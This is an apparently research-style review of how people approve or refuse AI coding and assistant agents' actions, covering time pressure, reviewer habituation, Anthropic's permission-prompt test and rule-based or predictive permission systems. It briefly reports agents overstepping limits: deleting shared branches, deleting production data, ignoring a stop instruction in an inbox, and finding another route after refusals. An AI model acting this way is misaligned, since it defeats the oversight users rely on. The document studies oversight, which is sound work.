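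Van Maanen and colleagues interpret the difference as a preference for agreeing that people have before they weigh the evidence. Such a preference would be reasonable, since the advice was right on 60 to 67% of trials. But when the AI's advice was right, the two distances were nearly equal, and in the second experiment the distance for agreeing was greater. People couldn't know whether the advice was right before looking at the X-ray, so a fixed starting preference can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also didn't compare levels of time pressure.

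### AI advice under a countdown

Permission prompts resemble advice, since the agent proposes an action and the reviewer accepts or refuses it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI. About half of the AI's estimates were very accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In each round, participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

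The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, where a person kept their earlier estimate, to 1, where they adopted the AI's. They also counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. A judgment counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share of tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
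| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The countdown made people rely somewhat more on the AI (p = 0.017). Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgments more often under the countdown, but the errors were larger when it did. With only 19 cases in each condition, neither result is very secure. On average, people with a countdown and AI advice were still more accurate than people with neither.

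The rise in reliance might also be smaller than it looks. People don't always give the same estimate twice, and the scale ignores direction, so even a change away from the AI's figure raises the score. If haste makes estimates more erratic, measured reliance will rise even if people don't defer to the AI more. But in a separate analysis that accounts for direction, people also gave the AI's figure more weight under the countdown (0.48, compared with 0.41 without it).

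In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

After a 2-second look, people changed their answer on 17.7% of trials, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. Most of these changes helped, because the system was much more accurate than they were. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was largest when they had the least time. They would have done better by always following the system. The researchers had expected hurried participants to accept more of the system's errors, but found no clear sign of this. The test was weak because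 each time condition contained only two errors.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) included many more wrong recommendations. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a person followed. Under time pressure, one clock counted down the session and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, though participants could take longer.

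In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. When the AI's recommendation came with the question, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked against the clock also kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In a second experiment, 316 people therefore each worked a single 20-minute block, either with or without time pressure. Overreliance on recommendations that came with the question was clearly higher under pressure (p = 0.008). Accuracy was similar across the forms of AI assistance, and people answered fastest when the recommendation came with the question.

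The carry-over in the first experiment may matter for reviewers. A reviewer who has rushed through prompts before a release might keep the same pace after the deadline, although the experiment covered only 20 minutes of work.

### When haste makes people ignore advice

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns emergency medicine, describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to switch from their first decision to an AI's recommendation when they had more time. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others on advice that arrives after a first decision. In that work, time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

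A plausible explanation is that people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least effort. Reconsidering takes time, so people who have already made up their minds tend to keep their first answer under a deadline. If they haven't had time to examine the evidence themselves, it is easier to accept the recommendation. This would fit the results of Hua and colleagues, who limited the time for looking at the faces but not for considering the system's answer.

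With an ordinary permission prompt, the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before forming a view and can accept it with one click, so time pressure is more likely to increase approvals than refusals. It could instead increase refusals if the team's rule is to refuse anything it hasn't checked, or if the reviewer has already decided that the agent shouldn't touch a certain folder.

More time seems to help people resist a wrong recommendation that they see first. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people had 10 to 25 seconds for each decision, and their average disagreement with wrong AI predictions was 0.15 higher at 25 seconds than at 10. But they may not use the extra time to think for themselves. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had a language model from the start of an essay task with people who first worked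 alone. Having the model from the start improved the essays when time was short, but tended to make them worse when there was enough time.

The same experiment tested people's recall of the information they had received. Extra time greatly improved recall among those who worked alone first, but not among those who could use the model from the start. Similarly, a longer deadline might do little to help a reviewer who reads the agent's summary first and sees no reason to look further.

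### A workplace where doctors took 1.2 seconds

Few organisations publish how long their employees spend on each approval, but one case has been documented at the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". An algorithm flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

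According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. According to one doctor who used to work there, signing a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) again described PxDx as a simple process that helps doctors get paid faster and is used for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* that the company also disputed a California lawsuit that made similar accusations.

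The pressure to work fast may have come partly from management. Managed Healthcare Executive summarises a later interview in which Debbie Day, a former medical director at Cigna, said the speed of reviews influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors.

These doctors were approving refusals to pay, so an approval blocked the patient's claim, whereas approving an AI agent's action lets it go ahead. In both cases, though, a person had to confirm or reject what software proposed. Former employees said that the doctors didn't see patient records. If so, v in the model was close to 0, and a few more seconds in front of the same screen would have changed little.

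The documents don't show how many denials were wrong or what the same doctors would have decided at a slower pace. Appeals are a poor measure of wrong denials because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica describes one patient whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover. Seven months after the patient had the test, an independent reviewer found it was justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

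### Whether people foresee the effect

No study appears to have asked people to predict how a deadline would change their decisions and then compared the prediction with what they did. The closest evidence concerns how confident people are in answers they have just given.

People who work without advice seem to notice that time pressure makes them less accurate. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, participants solved visual puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Accuracy was 0.59 standard deviations lower with the 10-minute limit than with no limit, and confidence was 0.69 standard deviations lower. Both were also lower with the 20-minute limit, although most people could comfortably finish in that time.

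With AI advice, time pressure may affect confidence much less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same pathology experiment as Rosbach and colleagues, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Hua and colleagues also found similar confidence whether people had seen the faces for 2 seconds or 10.

With AI help, the countdown raised the pathologists' average error by only about half a percentage point. They had little to notice, so their steady confidence doesn't prove that the advice hid the effects of haste. That confidence is more worrying when wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, because those errors did grow, but neither study reports how confident people were in those answers.

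In the face-matching task, people's confidence in their first answer did help predict whether they would adopt a wrong answer from the system. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had initially been guessing, compared with 6.7% if they had been sure. A reviewer who feels unsure about a command might therefore benefit from stopping before reading the agent's justification, since a wrong recommendation is most persuasive when the reviewer is unsure.

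Past behaviour may predict a hurried person's decisions better than their confidence does, provided that the behaviour was recorded under similar conditions. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided people into two groups by how much they over-relied on the AI. When people worked under time pressure in the first five-minute block, their group in that block predicted their group in the remaining three blocks. The researchers detected no such relationship when the first block had no time pressure, but only 41 people started that way, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

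A reviewer's record from quiet mornings may also be a poor guide to what they will approve before a release. In the illustrative model, a reviewer who forecasts from unhurried sessions, where a is 2, expects to catch 71% of dangerous actions. If a deadline cuts a to 0.5, they catch 41%.

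## How people review AI agents' actions in practice

Even the hurried reviewer in that model catches about three times as many dangerous actions as the people Anthropic tested in 2026. The company reported the test in its August announcement making auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the organisers introduced a seeded action by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous because only the text had changed.

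Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 16%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report asking the testers beforehand what they would do, but if they had all predicted that they would reject the command, 86% would have been wrong.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the result whether a few testers would have caught almost any such command or everyone had about a 14% chance of catching one. A person's record would help predict their next decision only in the first case.

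Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was arguing that its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, should replace most permission prompts. The count itself requires little interpretation, but it depends on the choice of testers, tasks and commands. Anthropic hasn't published the commands or a full account of the method.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to developers working on their own code. Anthropic's chart describes the testers as paid developers, so they could presumably read a shell command. But some may have read the dangerous command, understood it and approved it anyway because nothing of theirs was at risk. A developer with months of work in the same folder has more reason to refuse. Knowing how long each tester spent on the prompt would help distinguish these approvals from those given without reading it.

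Other features of the test could have inflated the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach can be hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In one of its examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A hurried reviewer could easily think the user had asked for that.

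### Different testers early and late

The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since nobody saw a dangerous command both early and late. If the organisers chose the command's position at random, the two groups should be alike apart from the number of prompts they had answered. Anthropic says only that the swap happened "partway through each session", so outsiders can't tell whether the position was random.

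The method matters because people who answer prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Suppose careful testers catch 22% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5%, and these rates stay constant throughout a session. If 70% of the people tested early are careful, the early catch rate is about 17%. If only hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%. These figures match Anthropic's, although no tester in the example became less vigilant. Choosing a random minute for the swap wouldn't solve the problem, because hasty testers would still have answered more prompts by then. The organisers would have to assign each tester a random prompt number and make sure everyone reached their number.

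Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, who had answered 50 or more prompts. If the catch rate never rose above 17%, an overall rate of 13.6% means the group had at most about 300 testers. With that many, chance could hardly explain the decline. With only 40, a 5% catch rate would mean two rejections, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.6% to 16.9%.

The late commands probably weren't harder to recognise, since the automatic reviewer blocked them at the same rate throughout. But Anthropic didn't publish how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, which would show whether they had become worse at spotting danger or more willing to approve. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts throughout, then d′, a measure of how well they told dangerous from harmless, fell from 0.93 to 0.24, but if that rate dropped from 3% to 0.5%, d′ didn't change.

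Some real decline seems likely, because people also became less responsive in earlier experiments on security warnings and long monitoring tasks. The size of the decline is much less certain than the overall catch rate.

### The same reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same people over time, though for a different kind of review. They studied pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Their records cover 11,429 reviews by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten pull requests.

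Reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. These rates are much lower than those for permission prompts because many reviews end in comments without a verdict. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest stayed the same.

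The average number of comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have examined the code as closely as before, so they consider habituation the more likely explanation. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, because reviewers who find fewer faults write fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

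The study rules out some other explanations. The pull requests didn't become smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Reviewers also took longer to respond, 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, but this includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent examining the code.

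Because the change took place over months, it is weak evidence about tiredness within a session. But it suggests that reviewers should account for how long they have worked with agents when they predict their own approvals, whether habit or better code caused the change.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic announced in August that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, it had reported 93%. If both figures cover comparable users, the rejection rate fell by more than half in less than five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. The models could have become more reliable, or users could have become less attentive.

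Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But careful reviewers would also approve most prompts if most actions were acceptable. Let b be the share of actions that are dangerous, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − bH − (1 − b)F

A 97% approval rate proves that reviewers miss dangerous actions only if more than 3% of all actions are dangerous. If 1% are dangerous, a reviewer who catches all of them and rejects 2% of the acceptable actions approves about 97% of prompts, and so does one who catches none and rejects 3% of the acceptable actions. The true share of dangerous actions may be far lower than 3%. In its March article, Anthropic reported testing its automatic reviewer on 52 real examples of overreach, and explained that the set was small because Claude first had to attempt something dangerous in a real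 session.

Anthropic sees the 39% rejection rate for plans as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely than permission prompts. That may be true, but a plan also contains many decisions, and a user can object to any of them. If each plan has 16 steps and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they will reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), even if they take no more care over each step than over a permission prompt. People may also reject plans as a convenient way to ask for better ones.

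Users' settings provide clearer evidence that many don't want to review every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users, in which case almost half have given the agent very broad permission, or only of those with a rule, in which case about a quarter have.

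Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Standing permissions remove routine requests, so they should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts.

People who turn off prompts may supervise the agent in other ways. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, gives an automatic-approval rate of about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% for those with 750 or more. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An interruption can stop an agent pursuing the wrong approach, but it will usually come too late to stop a command that deletes a folder in a second.

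Anthropic also examined real sessions with manual approval that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of them, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. This figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because the flagged sessions weren't typical, an AI model graded them, and some of the actions may have run under standing permissions.

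### What developers say governs their scrutiny

Salerno and colleagues surveyed developers about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Some also said they look only at certain parts of a request, such as the file name or the command.

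The possible consequences of an action seem to matter most to reviewers. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and nearly two thirds said the same about unexpected requests. Almost all were more willing to let an agent read files than do other things, and 82.2% were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment. Two thirds were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task, a mismatch reviewers would have to notice to recognise overreach.

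Developers also described being influenced by repetition and time pressure, which have little to do with how dangerous an action is. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." That developer would instead test the finished program and release it if it worked. Testing may reveal faulty code, but it won't necessarily show that the agent copied a password.

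These developers seem fairly realistic about how repetition and deadlines affect them. But they were describing habits they already knew, and the researchers didn't check the descriptions against logs. The participants were volunteers, many from the researchers' professional networks or online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

Developers may also overestimate how well they understand what they approve. Almost half of the 18 interviewees said they understood the agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, while 73% of the 115 survey respondents claimed full understanding. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent didn't do what they expected. On another occasion, the same developer refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. A logged rejection therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer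 prevented what they objected to.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since a request to read a harmless file needs little attention. But code review can't replace action review, because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code.

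Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness probably didn't make them careless. People who use agents all day may both hear about more incidents and answer more approval prompts, but a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

Wu and colleagues also relied entirely on self-reports, but the developers they surveyed readily admitted to approving actions without much scrutiny. Not everyone who reviews agents, then, believes they examine everything.

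### An eye-tracking test of careful review

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) compared what reviewers said with where they looked. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. Labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictitious AI tool, but people had written all the code before October 2021. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so any difference in how the two groups read it came from the label.

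An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. The researchers used total fixation time to measure how long people examined a passage and saccade length to measure thoroughness, because shorter jumps usually mean closer reading.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex 25-line passage. Many participants said in interviews afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their saccades, the jumps the eyes make between points, were nearly the same length as on unlabelled code.

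Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took greater care by spending more time, not by reading more closely. That conclusion depends on whether saccade length, the distance the eyes jump between fixations, measures thoroughness. A reviewer who pauses to work out whether a condition is correct may be thinking harder without making shorter jumps. The researchers inserted faults into the files but didn't measure how many of them reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

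Some participants underestimated the effect of the label. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code, but the researchers report that even these participants tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

The results apply only loosely to permission prompts. These reviewers had minutes for each file, a quiet room and no project on hold until they answered. The researchers found no clear change in fixation time from the first file to the last, but a one-hour session with four files is a weak test of fatigue.

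### Reports of damaged files

When people describe their review habits, they leave out many of the cases in which review failed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness without demonstrating any effect.

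The researchers judged that user review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the reviewer enough information to judge the action, and some reports belong to both groups. So in most of the 105 cases, the important decision was the earlier one to let the agent act without asking. One user turned off an editor's delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

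Close reading often wouldn't have helped with the uninformative prompts. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever `setup.py` contains. Another prompt showed a long chain of shell commands, only one of which changed a file, and offered the user a standing permission for all similar edits. A reviewer who predicts "I'll read every command" could do so and still approve a harmful action. In the drift-diffusion model, the visible text of such a command provides evidence for approval, so spending more time reading it makes a wrong answer more likely.

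Reviewers may also get little chance to learn from their errors. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the researchers could tell, later in 10% and not at all in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably larger, because people rarely report what they haven't noticed.

The reports can't show how often review fails, because they don't count sessions without an incident and a user who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to post about it. Other causes were more common than user review. The researchers attributed 168 reports partly to the AI model and 218 partly to the software that runs its commands.

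### What reviewers said and what they did

Of these studies, only the eye-tracking experiment recorded both what people said and what those same people did. The other comparisons compared one group's statements with another group's behaviour.

| What people said | What others recorded | Same people? |
|---|---|---|
| Many reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly (Khojah and colleagues) | Longer fixations, equally long saccades (Khojah and colleagues) | Yes |
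| 48% read permission requests carefully (Salerno and colleagues) | 14% rejected a clearly dangerous command (Anthropic) | No |
| 22% refuse blanket permission (Salerno and colleagues) | 62% had turned off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command (Anthropic) | No |
| 34% had become less careful about permission requests (Salerno and colleagues) | 52% approved more pull requests in the second half of their reviews (Yu and colleagues) | No |

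Although 48% of survey respondents say they read carefully, only 14% of testers rejected the command. If careful readers always recognise and refuse a clearly dangerous command, a group like the respondents should catch it at least 48% of the time. The testers caught it only about 17% of the time, even early in a session. The respondents may have overrated themselves, but the testers also had less to lose, and some people may read a command carefully without understanding what it does.

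The figures on blanket permission are compatible. Since 62% of users have granted it or turned off prompts at least once, the 22% who say they refuse it could all be among the other 38%. The last row also shows changes in the same direction, though approving more pull requests doesn't necessarily mean reviewing them less carefully.

The participants in the eye-tracking study described a review they had just finished, and the survey respondents described their usual habits, so neither group was predicting its own approvals. People may find it easier to admit that they have become less careful in general than to predict that they will approve a particular dangerous command. The developer who stopped caring about similar requests might still expect to notice one that would wipe a disk, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was supposed to be just as obvious.

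## Rules written in advance and software that predicts a user's approvals

A reviewer who expects to be careless by evening can set some rules in the morning and have software enforce them. If the rule is "never delete anything outside this folder", it no longer matters what the reviewer would decide when tired, or how well they could have predicted that decision. This is generally called advance commitment.

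Many permission systems offer three kinds of rule. "Allow" lets an action run without a prompt, "never" blocks it without a prompt, and "ask" brings up a prompt each time. Only allow and never rules commit the reviewer in advance, since an ask rule leaves the decision until the prompt arrives, when the reviewer may be tired or rushed.

A commitment also has to be hard to undo or ignore. Coleridge's porters failed because he could hire other men to scare them off, and a rule that a tired reviewer can delete in two clicks isn't much stronger. An instruction to the agent in ordinary language may be weaker still. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

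### A simulated day under three designs

Yan tested whether rules enforced by software protect people better than prompts. Yan recruited 121 US residents who didn't work in the software industry and kept 113 after applying exclusion criteria set beforehand. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

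The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model had screened the actions beforehand for whether they fitted the task. Eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

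| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions and reported feeling in control.

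Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, but later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group only, and they might have differed from the earlier ones. The extra recruits probably didn't cause the gap between rules and approving every action, because the gap was 25 points among the 94 people originally assigned at random, though only 16 of them were rule-writers.

### Why the rules settled so little

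The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for all four categories. By Yan's counts, the rules settled 74 of the 455 actions they covered, or 16%. Most of the reduction in prompts came from the five routine actions that no rule covered.

"Never" rules blocked 31 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered approval prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

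Choosing "ask" made some sense, because "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride and "always" would have paid for the lounge. In the private-information category, every request was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, but participants couldn't know that in advance. Twenty-three of them chose "ask" for this category and then approved 32 of 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

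People also hesitated to turn clear preferences into rules. Before the simulated day, everyone had judged two example actions in each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer had given the same answer to both examples in a category, either "never" or "do it automatically". Rule-writers wrote the corresponding rule in only 11 of those cases.

It is less clear why the rule-writers approved 67% of overreach prompts when people who reviewed every action approved only 40%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because anyone with a never rule for private information got no prompt about it, so the 67% leaves out the most reluctant people. If actions blocked by a never rule count as refusals and actions that ran under an allow rule count as approvals, the rule-writers' figure falls to 60%, which is still 20 points higher. For the request to read private messages, the same correction narrows the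 gap from 39 points to 19.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because the rule-writers spent about 9 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that approved everything. Rarity doesn't explain it either. Overreach made up 52% of the rule-writers' prompts and 39% of the other group's, so the rule-writers should have found it easier to expect. They may have felt that being consulted was the safeguard, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing the rules.

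Some of these approvals were probably harmless, because Yan counts any action the task didn't require as overreach. One of the seven overreaching actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 rule-writers who saw that prompt approved the call. Without that action, the approval rates are 61% and 32%, so the gap doesn't depend on it.

### Earlier preferences and later approvals

For each example question, participants had chosen beforehand between "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". Later outcomes matched these answers about 75% of the time among people who approved every action and 74% with automated review. Writing rules didn't produce a closer match.

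This study is among the closest in agent research to a test of self-forecasts, but participants answered questions about what the assistant should do rather than what they themselves would do. A participant who chose "Ask me first" wasn't predicting whether they would approve or refuse. The overall rate also includes necessary actions, nearly all of which people allowed, so it is weak evidence about the difficult ones.

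"Never" is the answer closest to a forecast of refusal. The rule-writers later received 56 prompts for overreach that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 (43%). Their earlier answers were still somewhat predictive, because they approved 70% of the other matched overreach prompts (78 of 112, by subtraction from Yan's totals). The 43% may be higher than it would be for everyone who said "never", since those who made it a rule received no prompt.

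Wording may explain some of these reversals. One example described an assistant that decides to read "your private messages, which you didn't ask it to touch". The later prompt was only "Read your private messages", so participants had to notice for themselves that this wasn't part of the task. Reviewers who predict that they will refuse dangerous requests may make a similar mistake by imagining each request with its danger already pointed out.

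### When people are tired

The study took participants about 11 minutes on average, and nothing in it was meant to tire them. It also involved no real money or messages. That makes it weak evidence about long working days, when standing rules should be most useful. Let n be the share of overreach that never rules block, q the share that reaches the user as a prompt, and r the share of those prompts that the user refuses. The total share blocked is

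n + qr

In Yan's study, the rules blocked 12.7% of overreach outright (n) and sent 81.2% to users as prompts (q). Users refused 33.2% of those prompts (r), which brought the total blocked to 39.6%. If tired people refused only 5% of overreach prompts under either design, asking them to approve every action would block 5% of overreach, while the rules would block about 17%, because tiredness does not affect n. If all 35 rule-writers had chosen "never" for private information, the rules alone would have blocked 33%, however tired people became.

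A real never rule would miss some actions, because software would sometimes fail to recognise that the rule covers them. In the study, Yan set the categories by hand. A separate prototype used an AI model to sort tools into categories from their names and descriptions. On 120 tools, some of them deliberately ambiguous, simulated never rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

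### How software learns from approvals

If people won't write decisive rules, software could infer their wishes from what they approve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests the simplest version, in which a user who always approves web searches stops getting prompts for them.

More elaborate systems estimate how likely the user is to approve each action. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that does this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It describes each proposed action with 13 numbers, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In general form, the prediction is

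p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃)))

where the x values describe the action, the w values are weights, and b is a constant. After each decision, the software adjusts the weights:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ

Here y is 1 if the developer approves and 0 if not, and η is a small number that sets how fast the software learns. If the software predicted 0.6 and the developer approves, the difference of 0.4 raises its predictions for similar actions.

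Hedwig compares its score with two thresholds. In a demonstration, actions above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 triggered a prompt. Before applying the score, Hedwig checks hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder. Approvals elsewhere can't weaken these constraints.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied a system that predicts whether a person will share data. To train it, they asked about 200 people how an assistant should handle imagined requests, for example whether a tax program could have their social security number. Participants chose from four answers: always share, share this time, don't share this time, and never share.

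The system combines two methods. The first gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with their age, education, use of AI and attitudes to privacy. The second, collaborative filtering, finds people who made similar decisions and uses their answers to predict the person's own, much as a shop recommends products that similar customers bought. The language model receives the most confident of these predictions as extra examples, then predicts "allow" or "deny" with a level of confidence.

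### How accurate the predictions are

Wu and colleagues' combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. The test data consisted of 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so software that always predicted "allow" would have been right 69% of the time and made about twice as many errors. For every 100 requests, the system would share data against the person's wishes about 5 times and withhold data they wanted to share about 10 times.

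Without a record of past decisions, the system had only the user's personal details and attitudes, and it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always predicted "allow". Adding one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%, and the full history of 4 to 16 raised it to 85.1%.

The system was more accurate when it decided only the requests for which its confidence was high. At a strict threshold, it decided 25.9% of requests and got 94.4% of those right. The rest would go back to the user.

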